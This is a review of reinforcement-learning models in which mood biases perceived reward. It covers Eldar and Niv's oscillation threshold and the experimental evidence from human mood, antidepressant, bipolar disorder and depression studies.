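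An agent just below the threshold might not look very different in practice from one just above it, because real rewards vary and each new surprise can restart an oscillation that was dying out. If f = 1.2, the learned value settles when rewards are perfectly constant, so the agent would pass a test that used such rewards. But if the supplier's orders vary slightly at random around 10, the learned value strays nearly five times as far from 10 as it would without a mood bias.

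A constant reward can also hide instability in an agent far above the threshold. If the learned value starts at exactly 10 and the mood is neutral, there is no prediction error and the value stays at 10 for any f. Eldar and Niv confirmed that oscillations need some initial prediction error, such as an unexpected change in the reward. One change is enough, so if the supplier's orders have been worth 8 for years and then rise to 10, the value learned by an agent above the threshold keeps cycling long after the rise.

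The oscillations also appeared when Eldar and Niv varied the starting conditions, gave the agent several states with random outcomes, removed the limits on mood, or made the effect of mood additive. So they do not depend on the specific way the main model combines mood and reward.

The additive version is easy to analyse. Perceived reward becomes r + bm, where b is the most that mood can add or subtract. Close to the resting point, b takes the place of r ln f, and the values fail to settle if

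b > 1 + η_v/η_h

With equal learning rates, the threshold is 2. For a reward of 10, this is a 20% boost, almost the same as in the multiplicative version. The size of the reward no longer appears in the formula, but b is still in units of reward, so switching from dollars to cents also changes what a given value of b means.

*State representation in mental illness* (Radulescu and Niv, 2019) uses the additive version to study how attention affects mood. The agent sees two features and learns a value for each. Its expectation is an average of the two values, weighted by its attention to each feature. With η_v = 0.25, η_h = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the agent is exactly at the threshold if it attends to only one feature. The simulation lasts only ten steps, about half a cycle, so it shows how moods begin but not whether they persist. The agent's mood is good on average if it attends to a feature with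 a low initial value, because outcomes keep exceeding its expectations, and bad if that initial value is high.

Attending equally to both features gives milder moods in the simulation because the low and high expectations cancel out, but it could make the agent less stable over a longer period. Each feature receives half of every update and contributes half of the expectation, so the overall expectation changes half as fast. This lowers the threshold for b from 1.5 to 1.25.

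### Which errors feed the mood

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood alters the prediction errors that update it. If an agent expects a reward of 12 and receives 10, but its good mood makes it perceive the 10 as 14, the prediction error is +2 and its mood improves further. If mood were instead updated with the unaltered error of −2, the agent would still learn from the inflated reward, but its mood would fall.

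This small change makes the agent much more stable. Eldar and colleagues use unaltered errors in the equations for their orchard, where m follows r − v and the bonus km affects only the learned value. For a single tree, the trace is −(η_m + η_v), which is negative for every k. The continuous version of the model therefore always settles, although it may overshoot a few times first. An agent that learns in separate steps can still overcorrect, but only if

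k > 1/η_v + 1/η_m − 1

With the settings used for the orchard, the limit is 6, well above the k of 1 in that example.

Updating mood with the unaltered error also makes the multiplicative model more stable. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Lavín, García and Fuentes, 2024) updates mood this way and models perceived reward as r × f^m, as Eldar and Niv do. With r = 10 and both learning rates at 0.1, this update raises the threshold above which values fail to settle from about f = 1.2 to about f = 6.7. The paper also limits f to at most 3, so with these settings its agent's values would always settle.

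Eldar and colleagues nevertheless describe mood swings in a way that fits the 2015 model better than their own equations. They say a good mood makes further pleasant surprises larger and more frequent, which improves the mood again. This feedback requires mood to respond to perceived reward. They also suggest that people are more prone to unstable moods if their expectations change much more slowly than their moods. This is true of the 2015 model, but in the orchard equations a smaller η_v raises the limit on k.

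Experiments are needed to tell which version describes people better, but an engineer can choose either. An agent whose mood uses unaltered errors keeps most of the benefit of faster learning when rewards change together, and it is much less likely to be misled by its own optimism. However, it needs access to the reward before mood alters it, which is easy to arrange in a program that calculates mood explicitly but may be impossible if a neural network has learned something like a mood by itself.

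### Cycling and one-way drift

Learned values can drift in cycles, as they do in Eldar and Niv's model, with each error eventually reversing. They can also drift in one direction and stay wrong or get steadily worse.

The cycles cannot grow without limit, because the mood signal stays between −1 and 1. Perceived reward therefore stays between r/f and r × f. Each update moves the learned value part of the way towards perceived reward, so the learned value cannot remain outside this range either. For a reward of 10 and an f of 1.5, the range is 6.7 to 15. If the effect of mood is additive and mood has no limits, the response never levels off, and swings above the threshold keep growing.

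The prediction errors must also average zero over each cycle, because the learned value ends the cycle where it began. The running average h returns to its starting value too, so it must also average zero. A lasting good or bad mood is therefore impossible in this model if the reward and learning rates are constant.

In the example with f = 1.5, the learned value averages about 10.5 rather than the true reward of 10, because the best mood adds 5 to each reward while the worst subtracts only 3.3. The learned value therefore not only cycles but is also slightly too high on average. *Mean Values at Hopf Points and Oscillation-Induced Gain Modulation* (2025) identifies the same effect in a broad class of systems in which a resting point gives way to a cycle, and shows that the average can end up far from the resting point. With an additive bias, the good and bad halves of the cycle are symmetric,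 so the average is exactly the true reward.

An unequal bias could make the one-way error larger. Radulescu and Niv suggest that a person may develop persistent depression if bad moods affect perceived reward more strongly than good ones, or if mood falls faster than it rises. In Eldar and Niv's equations, only the faster fall in mood could keep h below zero on average. A stronger effect of bad moods would lower the average learned value, but the prediction errors would still sum to zero over each cycle.

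Mood cycling also depends on the agent having expectations that can catch up with outcomes. The model that best fitted people's mood ratings in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* has no learned values. Mood is a fading sum of perceived outcomes, each of which includes a bonus proportional to the previous mood. If the sum normally keeps 78% of its value from one step to the next, a positive bias raises this percentage, so moods last longer but do not reverse by themselves. If the bias pushes it above 100%, mood escalates in one direction, because the model has no expectations that could rise and make a good outcome disappointing.

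Over a short period, the two kinds of movement can look the same. An auditor who watched the purchasing agent between its 11th and 35th orders would see its valuation of the supplier climb steadily from 10 to 14.5 while the orders stayed the same. It would take at least another ten orders or so for the auditor to see the valuation clearly start to fall.

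## What experiments on people show about mood and reward

The cycles in Eldar and Niv's model occur only if surprising outcomes change a person's mood and mood changes how large later rewards seem. More than 18,000 people have taken part in tests of the first effect. The evidence for the second comes from a few experiments, the largest with 64 volunteers.

### Surprises and momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Prizes went up to £3. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. This equation explained their ratings better than the alternatives:

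happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over every trial j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. If the person gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payout and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payout minus that average. The baseline w₀ differs from person to person, and the forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count less.

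All three weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) were positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. When a gamble has just finished, its two terms add up to

w₂EV + w₃(payout − EV) = w₃ × payout − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

so a person who expected more is less happy with the same payout. Suppose w₂ is 4 points of happiness per pound and w₃ is 8. Winning £2 from a gamble worth £1 on average adds 12 points, but winning £2 from a gamble worth £1.50 adds only 10.

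A high expectation improves mood before the outcome arrives. Rutledge and colleagues showed this with another 21 people by hiding the results of about half the gambles. Happiness still rose with a gamble's average payout when players never saw the result. This fits the temporal-difference error, which is already positive when an offer is better than a typical one.

The equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. Total earnings mattered much less. The volunteers started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The three weights were also positive in another group of 22 people who could always see their running total.

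On smartphones, 18,420 people played a shorter version. Rutledge and colleagues divided most of them into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group. The same pattern appeared in players' very first ratings, before they could have formed a habit of answering in a certain way. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) then repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the replication as successful, with the original results mostly confirmed.

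### Which surprises count

These gambling tasks required no learning, because the screen showed what each gamble could pay. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave 75 people a task that did require learning, in which they bet on one of two racing cars. The players could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience which car won more often. The points varied at random and were unrelated to the chances of winning.

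Players' happiness tracked errors in their estimates of the chance of winning. If a player thinks a car has a 70% chance, a win is an error of +0.3 and a loss is an error of −0.7, whether 10 points or 100 were at stake. Players did consider the points when choosing, and often backed the less likely car when its prize was large enough to justify the risk. But the size of a prize had no detectable effect on how happy they were after winning it.

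This result poses a problem for the feedback loop in Eldar and Niv's model. If mood depends only on how surprising a win is, making the prize look bigger doesn't affect mood, which breaks the loop. The loop could still work in tasks where people have to learn how large the rewards are, because errors in predicting size would then help them learn. It could also work if mood changed how good a win or loss seemed in itself.

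Blain and Rutledge also compared a stable race, in which one car always had an 80% chance of winning, with a volatile one, in which the favourite changed every 20 trials. The players' learning rate was 0.16 in the stable race and 0.47 in the volatile one, but their happiness depended on about the same number of past trials in both. In Eldar and Niv's equations, faster learning with an unchanged mood rate raises the threshold for cycles, so people's values should be less prone to cycling when the world is volatile.

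### How long an event affects mood

The average forgetting factor in the scanner experiment was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. The effect of past rewards also faded quickly in other experiments, with a factor of 0.67 in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* and 0.40 in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*. A running average with a learning rate of η_m keeps 1 − η_m of its old value at each step, so a factor of 0.61 corresponds to a mood learning rate of 0.39, compared with the 0.1 that Eldar and Niv used in their main simulation. Much of what these sliders measure may therefore be brief emotion.

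Keren and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that recent events matter most in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*. They used the same kind of gambling task but redefined expectation in the equation. In the standard version, a person expects the average payout of the gamble on the screen. In their version, a person expects the average of all outcomes so far, and mood depends on the sum of these expectations.

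Early outcomes then carry more weight because they enter more of the averages. Without the forgetting factor, the first of ten outcomes has a weight of 1 in the first average, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on, for a total of about 2.9. The tenth outcome enters only the last average, so its total weight is 1/10.

Keren and colleagues compared the two versions by using each to predict every mood rating from the ratings before it. When outcomes were random, the new version's typical squared error was slightly lower, at 0.0165 against 0.0171 for the standard version. The difference was larger when the experimenters arranged long runs of good and bad surprises and adjusted them to each person's reactions (0.0137 against 0.0160), and among depressed adolescents (0.0043 against 0.0072). The new version also did better than four modified forms of the standard one.

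In the new version, mood still responds quickly to the latest outcomes, because the effect of each prediction error fades with time, but it also has a slower component dominated by early experience. Eldar and Niv's model has only the quick response. Without that response, mood would depend mostly on early events and be a poor guide to momentum, because it would barely reflect whether things were improving now.

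### Mood declines during dull tasks

People's moods also get worse during experiments even if nothing bad happens. Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023), in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, found this in 19 groups totalling 28,482 people. They call it "Mood Drift Over Time", which is unrelated to drift in learned values. Among 886 people who rested or did a simple task online, mood fell by about 1.9% of the scale per minute, or 13.8% after a little over seven minutes. The decline was no faster when people rated their mood more often or expected a longer wait.

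A running average of prediction errors does not obviously predict this decline in mood. One group played gambles with random results and prediction errors that averaged zero, yet their moods fell about as fast as those of people staring at a cross. Jangraw and colleagues suggest that people expect a certain rate of reward from their time and that monotonous tasks fall short of it. If so, each dull minute brings a small negative prediction error that the experimenter's equation leaves out.

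Their other results are consistent with this. Mood fell only half as fast in a smartphone gambling game, and it did not fall among 450 people who spent seven minutes doing whatever they liked. But some of the decline may be a loss of arousal. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat*, ratings of excitement and stress both fell as the task went on, although less stress would normally mean a better mood.

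The decline may also explain part of the advantage that Keren and colleagues found. Mood fell over time in their random task too, and a model whose expectation changes slowly can fit a slow trend that the standard equation misses. Adding a simple time term to the standard equation improved its predictions only slightly in the smartphone data.

### The wheel of fortune

The best-known evidence that mood changes later valuation is Eldar and Niv's wheel-of-fortune experiment. They tested 64 people and excluded eight who did no better than chance in the final game, leaving 56. The volunteers first played 42 rounds with three slot machines, which paid 25 cents with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A wheel then spun for 42 seconds. Eldar and Niv had rigged it so that half the players won $7 and half lost $7. The volunteers then played two more games, each with three new machines and the same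 probabilities.

In the final game, players chose between machines from different games without seeing the results. They still earned 50 cents for each win, so they had a reason to pick the machines they thought were best. The important choices were between machines with equal odds, one from before the wheel and one from after it.

On average, winning on the wheel raised people's moods by 0.38 in the next game, on a scale from −5 to 5, and losing lowered them by 0.97. By the third game, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically clear. A forgetting factor of 0.61 per trial would have reduced the $7 to the equivalent of 22 cents after seven rounds and to almost nothing after 21. The size of the gap in the next game therefore suggests that the wheel also affected something that changes more slowly than momentary happiness.

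All the volunteers completed the Hypomanic Personality Scale, a questionnaire on which people with less stable moods or a higher risk of bipolar disorder tend to score higher. Only the high scorers' choices depended on the result of the wheel. They favoured the later machines if they had won and the earlier ones if they had lost.

Brain scans showed a matching pattern in the striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity reflects prediction errors. In high scorers, it responded more strongly to 25-cent rewards after a win at the wheel and more weakly after a loss. Its response to the machines did not change, so the wheel had not simply made these people more alert. Boredom cannot explain the difference between winners and losers either, because both groups spent the same time on the task.

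#### How strong the evidence is

The result for choices is statistically fragile. Eldar and Niv ran the experiment on 30 people outside the scanner and 26 inside it, and report a p-value of 0.05 for each group. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. The test statistics give unrounded p-values of about 0.053 for both groups, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Still, the two separate groups showed the same pattern, and combining their p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.02, which is stronger evidence than either group provides alone.

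The link between mood bias and personality is also uncertain. Eldar and Niv estimated f for each person from their choices, and it correlated with the questionnaire score at r = 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. With 56 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.52, so the true link could be strong or almost absent.

During the games, the volunteers had also estimated how often each machine paid out, and the wheel did not bias these estimates (p = 0.88). Eldar and Niv take this as a sign that mood changes how much a reward seems to be worth but not how often people think it comes. Their reading is reasonable and fits their model, but one of their two measures of the players' opinions of the machines still showed no effect.

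Eldar and Niv also consider two other explanations. People who had just won $7 might have valued an extra 25 cents more because they were richer. That would require each extra dollar to be worth more than the last, but economists usually find the reverse, and it would not explain why only high scorers were affected. The surprise might also have changed people's moods and their view of later rewards separately, rather than changing that view through mood. They point out that moods could still become unstable in this case, as long as better-looking rewards kept causing further surprises.

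A change in learning rate could produce similar choices. *What is in the feedback?* describes an earlier experiment in which a happy mood was associated with faster learning but no clear change in performance. Suppose a player's learned value for each machine starts at zero and the player tries each machine 14 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learned value reaches about 77% of the true value on average, and with a rate of 0.15 it reaches about 90%. Machines tried in a good mood would then seem better because the player had learned more about them. The brain scans count against this explanation, because faster learning should make each later reward less surprising and weaken the brain's response to it.

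*Nature Communications* published a correction to the paper in 2017 and appended it to the article without changing the text, so both are worth reading. It matters more for the theory that the experiment exposed each person to only one mood-changing event and measured what followed, so it did not show anyone's mood and valuations going through a cycle. Eldar and Niv say that testing this would take several such events in a row.

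### A second wheel, with an antidepressant

*A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (Michely, Eldar and colleagues, 2020) is the closest thing to a replication, though it is not independent because Eldar helped to run it. Sixty-four healthy volunteers took 20 milligrams of the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo every day for a week. They learned which images were likely to earn them 3 pence, and on the first and last days they also spun a wheel of fortune. Each person won between £7 and £9 on one of these days and lost a similar amount on the other.

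This is a better design than the original because each person experienced both outcomes. Across the whole sample, people preferred images they had seen in the better mood (p = 0.004). The effect was only just significant in a second analysis that allowed for how many rewards each image had produced (p = 0.049). A session without a wheel showed that the drug's effect did not come from a general preference for earlier or later images.

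Citalopram made the bias stronger after a win but not after a loss. It did not change how happy people felt after either outcome or how well they learned. Michely and colleagues suggest that this is why antidepressants take time to work. On their account, the drug improves mood indirectly, by making rewards count for more when a person is already in a good mood. The extra reward then gradually improves the mood further. A one-week study of healthy people can show the first step of this process but not the gradual improvement.

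The bias measured in the whole sample is probably larger than the bias in people who are not taking the drug, since half the volunteers were taking it and it increased the effect. Even so, the study supports Eldar and Niv's main claim and extends it, because the average bias did not depend on selecting people with unstable moods.

In the same study, people also saw some images from an earlier session again, before or after the wheel, but without any rewards. Citalopram strengthened the effect of a good mood on these images too, so people later preferred the ones they had seen again after a win. In Eldar and Niv's original model, a learned value changes only when a reward arrives. If the citalopram finding holds up, recalling an old value in a good mood may be enough to raise it, without a new reward.

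### Mood and risk taking

Mood can also affect choices without changing what anyone has learned. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, tested this with groups of 15, 23 and 23 people. The volunteers alternated between a quiz, rigged to produce runs of success and failure, and an unrelated task in which they chose whether to accept a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force. They could see how much money they might win or lose, but never found out how well they had squeezed.

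People in a better mood accepted more challenges than the money and difficulty alone would predict (p = 0.028). Vinckier and colleagues model the appeal of a challenge as

k_g × p × gain − k_l × (1 − p) × loss

where p is the person's estimated chance of success, and k_g and k_l are the weights given to gains and losses. Suppose a challenge has a 60% chance of success, a gain of €3 and a loss of €4. With both weights at 1, its appeal is 0.2. If a good mood raises the weight on gains to 1.2, the appeal rises to 0.56. If a bad mood instead raises the weight on losses to 1.2, the appeal falls to −0.12, and the person may decline.

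The brain recordings fit this pattern. When recent quiz results implied a good mood, activity between tasks rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, and people gave gains more weight on trials when this activity was higher. When the results implied a bad mood, the anterior insula, which responds to pain and other unpleasant events, was more active, and people gave losses more weight on trials when its activity was higher. However, the volunteers in the scanner did not rate their moods, so Vinckier and colleagues estimated them from the quiz results with a model they had fitted to another group.

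That model, from a second laboratory, also supports the feedback loop. It fitted the mood ratings best when it assumed that a good mood makes quiz feedback seem better than it is (p = 0.01). Such a bias could repair the loop even if happiness does not depend on the size of rewards, because it acts on success and failure themselves. But the best version of the model left out expectations and calculated mood by adding up recent feedback, with different weights for right and wrong answers. Rutledge and colleagues would have predicted that a correct answer improves mood more when the person doubts it, but the quiz results showed no sign of this.

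Jangraw and colleagues also found that people who had just rested for about six minutes or longer started the next gambling game in a worse mood and gambled less in its first four rounds. But those whose moods had fallen fastest did not gamble less than the others, so the rest period may have affected choices in some other way, such as by making people less alert.

### Mood from day to day

Moods produced in the laboratory last minutes, while the cycles in bipolar disorder usually take months. To see whether learning and mood are connected over longer periods, Eldar, Roth and colleagues followed ten people for a week (*Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, 2018). The volunteers rated their moods four times a day and played a learning game on their phones twice a day while wearing heart-rate sensors and EEG sensors, which record the brain's electrical activity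 from the scalp.

Two learning processes explained the volunteers' choices better than one. The fast process had forgotten everything by the end of the day, while the slow one kept what it had learned. The researchers trained a program to estimate each process's prediction errors from the EEG. When the fast process's errors were easier to detect in a session, the person's mood tended to improve over the next four hours, and when the slow process's were, mood tended to be better a day later. Heart-rate signals predicted neither change.

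It isn't clear what this detectability measures. Eldar and his co-authors interpret it as responsiveness to reward, but it was not consistently related to how well people played or how much they learned. It also concerns the strength of a brain signal, so it does not show that better-than-expected outcomes in daily life improve mood hours later.

The same study provides the most direct test of the mood bias outside the laboratory. It found no significant link between the value people placed on a coin and their mood at the time, even though moods varied over 61% of the scale on average. According to the mood-bias theory, coins should have been worth more to people in good moods. The value of a coin did vary from one session to the next, and this affected which images people later preferred. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, though a large and reliable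 one would have been harder to miss.

Larger studies are under way. Eldar (2025) reports in *Mood as a vehicle of reinforcement learning* that researchers in a large study could predict people's moods up to five days in advance using phones and wearable EEG. Eldar, Michael Hallquist and Alexandre Dombrovski were due to present the results of their four-week experiment at the symposium in May 2026. According to APS, the results show that stronger learning from rewards and punishments precedes changes in mood. Neither announcement gives the size of the effects or the accuracy of the predictions.

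Both announcements concern signals that come before a change in mood, so they are mainly relevant to the first half of the loop. A related project described by DNPL, a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, would test the second half. The laboratory plans to scan people while they choose between images that they first saw in different moods in daily life. If the mood bias works outside the laboratory, people should prefer the images they first saw in a better mood.

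## Depression and bipolar disorder as faults in the signal

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a lucky or unlucky spin affected later choices only among volunteers with less stable moods. People with bipolar disorder have far less stable moods than those volunteers. They go through episodes of depression and of mania, a state of unusual energy and confidence in which they often take reckless risks. An episode can last weeks or months. People with major depression have long periods of low mood and may lose pleasure in things they used to enjoy, a symptom called anhedonia.

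Several researchers have tried to explain depression and bipolar disorder as faults in a reward learner. Each explanation proposes a fault in a specific part, such as the mood bias or one of the learning rates, so experiments can test it. Some of the explanations predict opposite results.

### Bipolar disorder as an excessive mood bias

Mason, Eldar and Rutledge (2017), in *Mood instability and reward dysregulation*, propose that people with bipolar disorder have the same feedback between mood and reward as everyone else, but with a stronger mood bias, so that a normal change in mood escalates. In their simulations, the strongest bias led to more severe episodes and less time in remission, according to the Rutledge Lab's summary, *Does bipolar disorder affect how we perceive rewards?*

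Eldar and Niv's equations suggest why the episodes would be more severe. If f rises from 1.5 to 2, the maximum perceived value of a reward of 10 rises from 15 to 20, so expectations can swing more widely.

The length of mood cycles is harder to explain. With a value learning rate of 0.16 and a mood learning rate of 0.39, both typical of the laboratory tasks, a cycle close to the threshold takes about 25 outcomes, or a few minutes of gambling. For someone who experiences 20 outcomes a day, a six-month cycle would require both rates to be about 0.0017. If only one outcome a day is important enough to count, both rates could be about 0.035. The theory can therefore explain cycles this long only if learning and mood change much more slowly than most experiments have measured.

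Chang and Chou (2018), in *A Dynamical Bifurcation Model of Bipolar Disorder Based on Learned Expectation*, also find that mood starts to cycle by itself when a person's sensitivity passes a threshold. They contrast this with earlier models in which mood has two stable states and a person stays in one until something pushes them into the other. *A critical evaluation of dynamical systems models of bipolar disorder* describes a model that changes as the illness progresses. Early on, the time between episodes depends heavily on outside events, but later the episodes come at regular intervals regardless of those events. If so, stressful events should disturb the timing of episodes more in people who have recently become ill.

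### A roulette test in patients

Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, tested the mood-bias theory by reanalysing brain scans of 21 people with bipolar disorder and 21 similar people without it. None of the patients was in a major episode. The scans came from an earlier study in which everyone played 272 rounds of roulette, with a 25% or 75% chance of winning and either £3 or £9 at stake.

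Suppose a player has a 75% chance of winning £9 and otherwise loses £9. The average result is a gain of £4.50, so a win is £4.50 better than expected. If a lucky streak makes £9 seem like £11, that surprise grows to £6.50. Moningka and Mason calculated both the ordinary and the biased surprise for every round. They then checked whether the biased surprise explained any activity that the ordinary one did not in the ventral striatum, part of the region that responds to prediction errors.

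The patients showed the bias, with a moderate effect of 0.54 standard deviations (p = 0.0063). In the comparison group the effect was 0.18 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). However, under the theory, patients have a stronger bias than other people, so the important comparison is between the two groups, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations, so the patients' bias could be much stronger than other people's or no stronger at all.

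Moningka and Mason suggest that some members of the comparison group had fairly unstable moods, which would have made the groups more alike. They found some evidence of this. They also used simpler methods, which did not need the mood-bias parameter, to check for a carryover from earlier rounds, and again found it only in the patients.

The experiment tested only part of the feedback loop. Players could see the odds, so they had nothing to learn, and their expectations could not rise to meet inflated rewards as they do in Eldar and Niv's model. For the same reason, Moningka and Mason could not estimate each person's mood bias from their choices, so they used the average bias of Eldar and Niv's high-scoring volunteers for everyone. Players did not rate their mood during the game, so the "mood" was just a running total of surprises.

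Most of the patients were taking medication, such as lithium or valproate, although none had taken antipsychotics in the previous six months. The drugs may have hidden a larger difference between the groups. The strength of the biased signal did not depend on the patients' remaining symptoms. Moningka and Mason take this as a sign that the bias is a lasting feature of the disorder.

One result contradicted Moningka and Mason's prediction that patients would have a stronger connection between the striatum and the left anterior insula, a region whose activity followed the running total of surprises in both groups. When the biased surprises were larger, the connection became stronger in the comparison group and weaker in the patients. This was the largest difference between the groups, at 1.07 standard deviations. Moningka and Mason suggest that the insula may help people see a new reward in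 the context of a lucky streak, so that they don't mistake luck for a lasting improvement. They call this interpretation speculative because they arrived at it after seeing the result.

### Caution after a win

People with bipolar disorder may have a normal response to good luck but lack a habit that keeps it in check. Scholl, Panchal and colleagues (2025), in *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, looked for such a habit in 37 volunteers at low risk of bipolar disorder, 40 at high risk and 35 patients. The participants chose between gambles at home, on up to 50 days. The model of their choices calculates the appeal of a gamble as

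p × gain − weight × (1 − p) × loss

and allows the weight on losses to change after each result. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 100 points or losing 80. With a weight of 1, its appeal is 10. If a win on the previous gamble raises the weight to 1.3, the appeal falls to −2.

Low-risk volunteers became more cautious after a win than after a loss. High-risk volunteers changed less, and patients barely changed. The trend across the three groups was weak, with a 95% interval that only just excluded zero (−0.11 to −0.0003). Patients also gave less weight to losses in general.

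Scholl and colleagues say that these results differ from those of Eldar and Niv, who found that a win made later rewards more attractive to people with unstable moods. The two findings could still be compatible. In Eldar and Niv's equations, caution after a win would resemble an f below 1, which dampens swings. Patients who lack this caution would be closer to f = 1, where mood has no effect. They would lose the damping, but they would not cycle without some other source of positive feedback. The comparison is loose, because the gambling task measured choices rather than how large the rewards seemed.

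The patients' moods varied more from day to day, but winning or losing points changed their happiness about as much as it changed other people's. This counts against the idea that the patients react more strongly to every surprise. The study also found no reliable link between a person's mood on a given day and their choices.

If lithium works by correcting a fault in how people respond to wins, it should restore their caution. In a six-week double-blind trial, 19 of the patients took lithium and 16 took a placebo. Lithium changed neither the patients' choices nor their symptoms. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the groups were small and doctors mainly use lithium to prevent future episodes, which is hard to measure in six weeks.

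*Neurocomputational mechanisms of reward-based online mood regulation in adolescents with bipolar disorder* (Xia, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 adolescents with bipolar disorder, all depressed at the time, with 20 who had major depression. It used the gambling task and happiness equation from the experiments on healthy people. Surprises affected mood about equally in the two groups (p = 0.852). The adolescents with bipolar disorder gambled more often (65% vs. 55% of the time) and chose the option with the better average payout less often (57% vs. 62%).

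The two groups differed in what they chose but not measurably in how the results made them feel. With only 45 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and without a healthy comparison group it can't show whether both groups' reactions were abnormal. It also measured how surprises change mood, whereas the mood-bias theory is mainly about how mood changes the way the next reward is perceived.

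### Are depressed people's expectations too high or too low?

Eldar and colleagues suggest that some depression comes from learning too slowly from bad outcomes. Expectations then stay too high, and outcomes keep falling short of them. Their evidence is indirect. Low serotonin function seems to impair learning from bad outcomes, and researchers have linked it to both depression and risk taking, which often occur together.

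Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, argue for the reverse. They build on a proposal by Bennett and Niv that depressed people give too much weight to bad outcomes, so their expectations are too low. The table shows what each kind of learner would expect when outcomes of +1 and −1 are equally likely.

| Learner | Learning rate for good surprises | Learning rate for bad surprises | Learned value | Average prediction error |
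|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow to learn from bad outcomes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Over-weights bad outcomes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The optimist in the second row should take too many risks, and the pessimist in the third should take too few. If mood is a running average of prediction errors, the pessimist should be in a good mood, because results keep turning out better than expected. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this explains why most people are both fairly cheerful and averse to risk. Botvinick and colleagues therefore need a different link between learning and mood, and they propose that low mood directly expresses low expectations.

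They support this link with the happiness equation, in which a higher expected value raises happiness. But the equation usually gives more weight to prediction errors than to expectations. With the weights of 4 and 8 used earlier, the pessimist's expectation of −0.33 lowers happiness by 1.33 points, and the average surprise of 0.33 raises it by 2.67, so the pessimist should be happier than the balanced learner.

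The theory can avoid this problem if depressed people spend more time anticipating outcomes than experiencing them. Someone who expects a party to be miserable and stays at home has the low expectation without the pleasant surprise. Botvinick and colleagues say that avoidance probably helps sustain depression, but they don't use this point to answer the objection.

#### Losing the optimistic neurons

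Botvinick and his co-authors, most of whom work at DeepMind, also suggest a biological cause, drawing partly on AI research. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent keeps many estimates of the same value. Some shift more after good surprises and become optimistic, while others shift more after bad surprises and become pessimistic. Together they describe the range of possible outcomes. Recordings from animals' dopamine neurons, which signal prediction errors, suggest that the brain does something similar.

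Suppose five estimates learn from the same two equally likely outcomes, +1 and −1. If the learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes makes up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each estimate's total learning rate, the estimates settle at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and their average is 0. If the two highest estimates are lost, the average drops to −0.4, even though the other three still work as before.

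Studies of rodents have found that chronic stress silences some dopamine neurons. A random loss of neurons would weaken learning from good and bad outcomes alike, but many studies of depression find that only learning from good outcomes suffers. Botvinick and colleagues therefore propose that the silenced neurons are mostly optimistic ones. They call this the most speculative part of their theory. They reproduce low mood, weaker responses to reward and aversion to risk in simulations, but report no new experiments.

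#### A low mood that sustains itself

A third explanation does not involve a change in learning rates. Eldar and colleagues suggest that an intense or long-lasting bad mood can keep deepening through the mood bias until learned values fall enough to match the rewards, which the mood makes seem smaller. In this account, expectations may start out normal and become too low during the episode.

In people with major depression, drugs that act on serotonin change the perception of emotional information before mood visibly improves. The explanation above predicts this order, as it did for the healthy volunteers who took citalopram, but the order does not show that the change in perception causes the recovery.

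In Eldar and Niv's equations, the low expectations eventually lead to pleasant surprises, which push mood into a high phase if the mood bias is above the threshold. People with major depression do not become manic, so a bias below the threshold would fit them better. A bad event could then cause a long dip in mood followed by only a small rebound. But such a dip fades by itself, so this version does not explain depression that lasts for years.

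### How depressed people learn

Experiments on learning rates mildly favour the pessimistic account. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 had depression, anxiety or both. Only 14 of the articles had estimated separate learning rates for reward and punishment, so Pike and Robinson used simulations to put all the results on a common scale. Patients learned faster from punishment than controls did, and very slightly more slowly from reward. Eldar and colleagues' explanation requires patients to learn more slowly from punishment.

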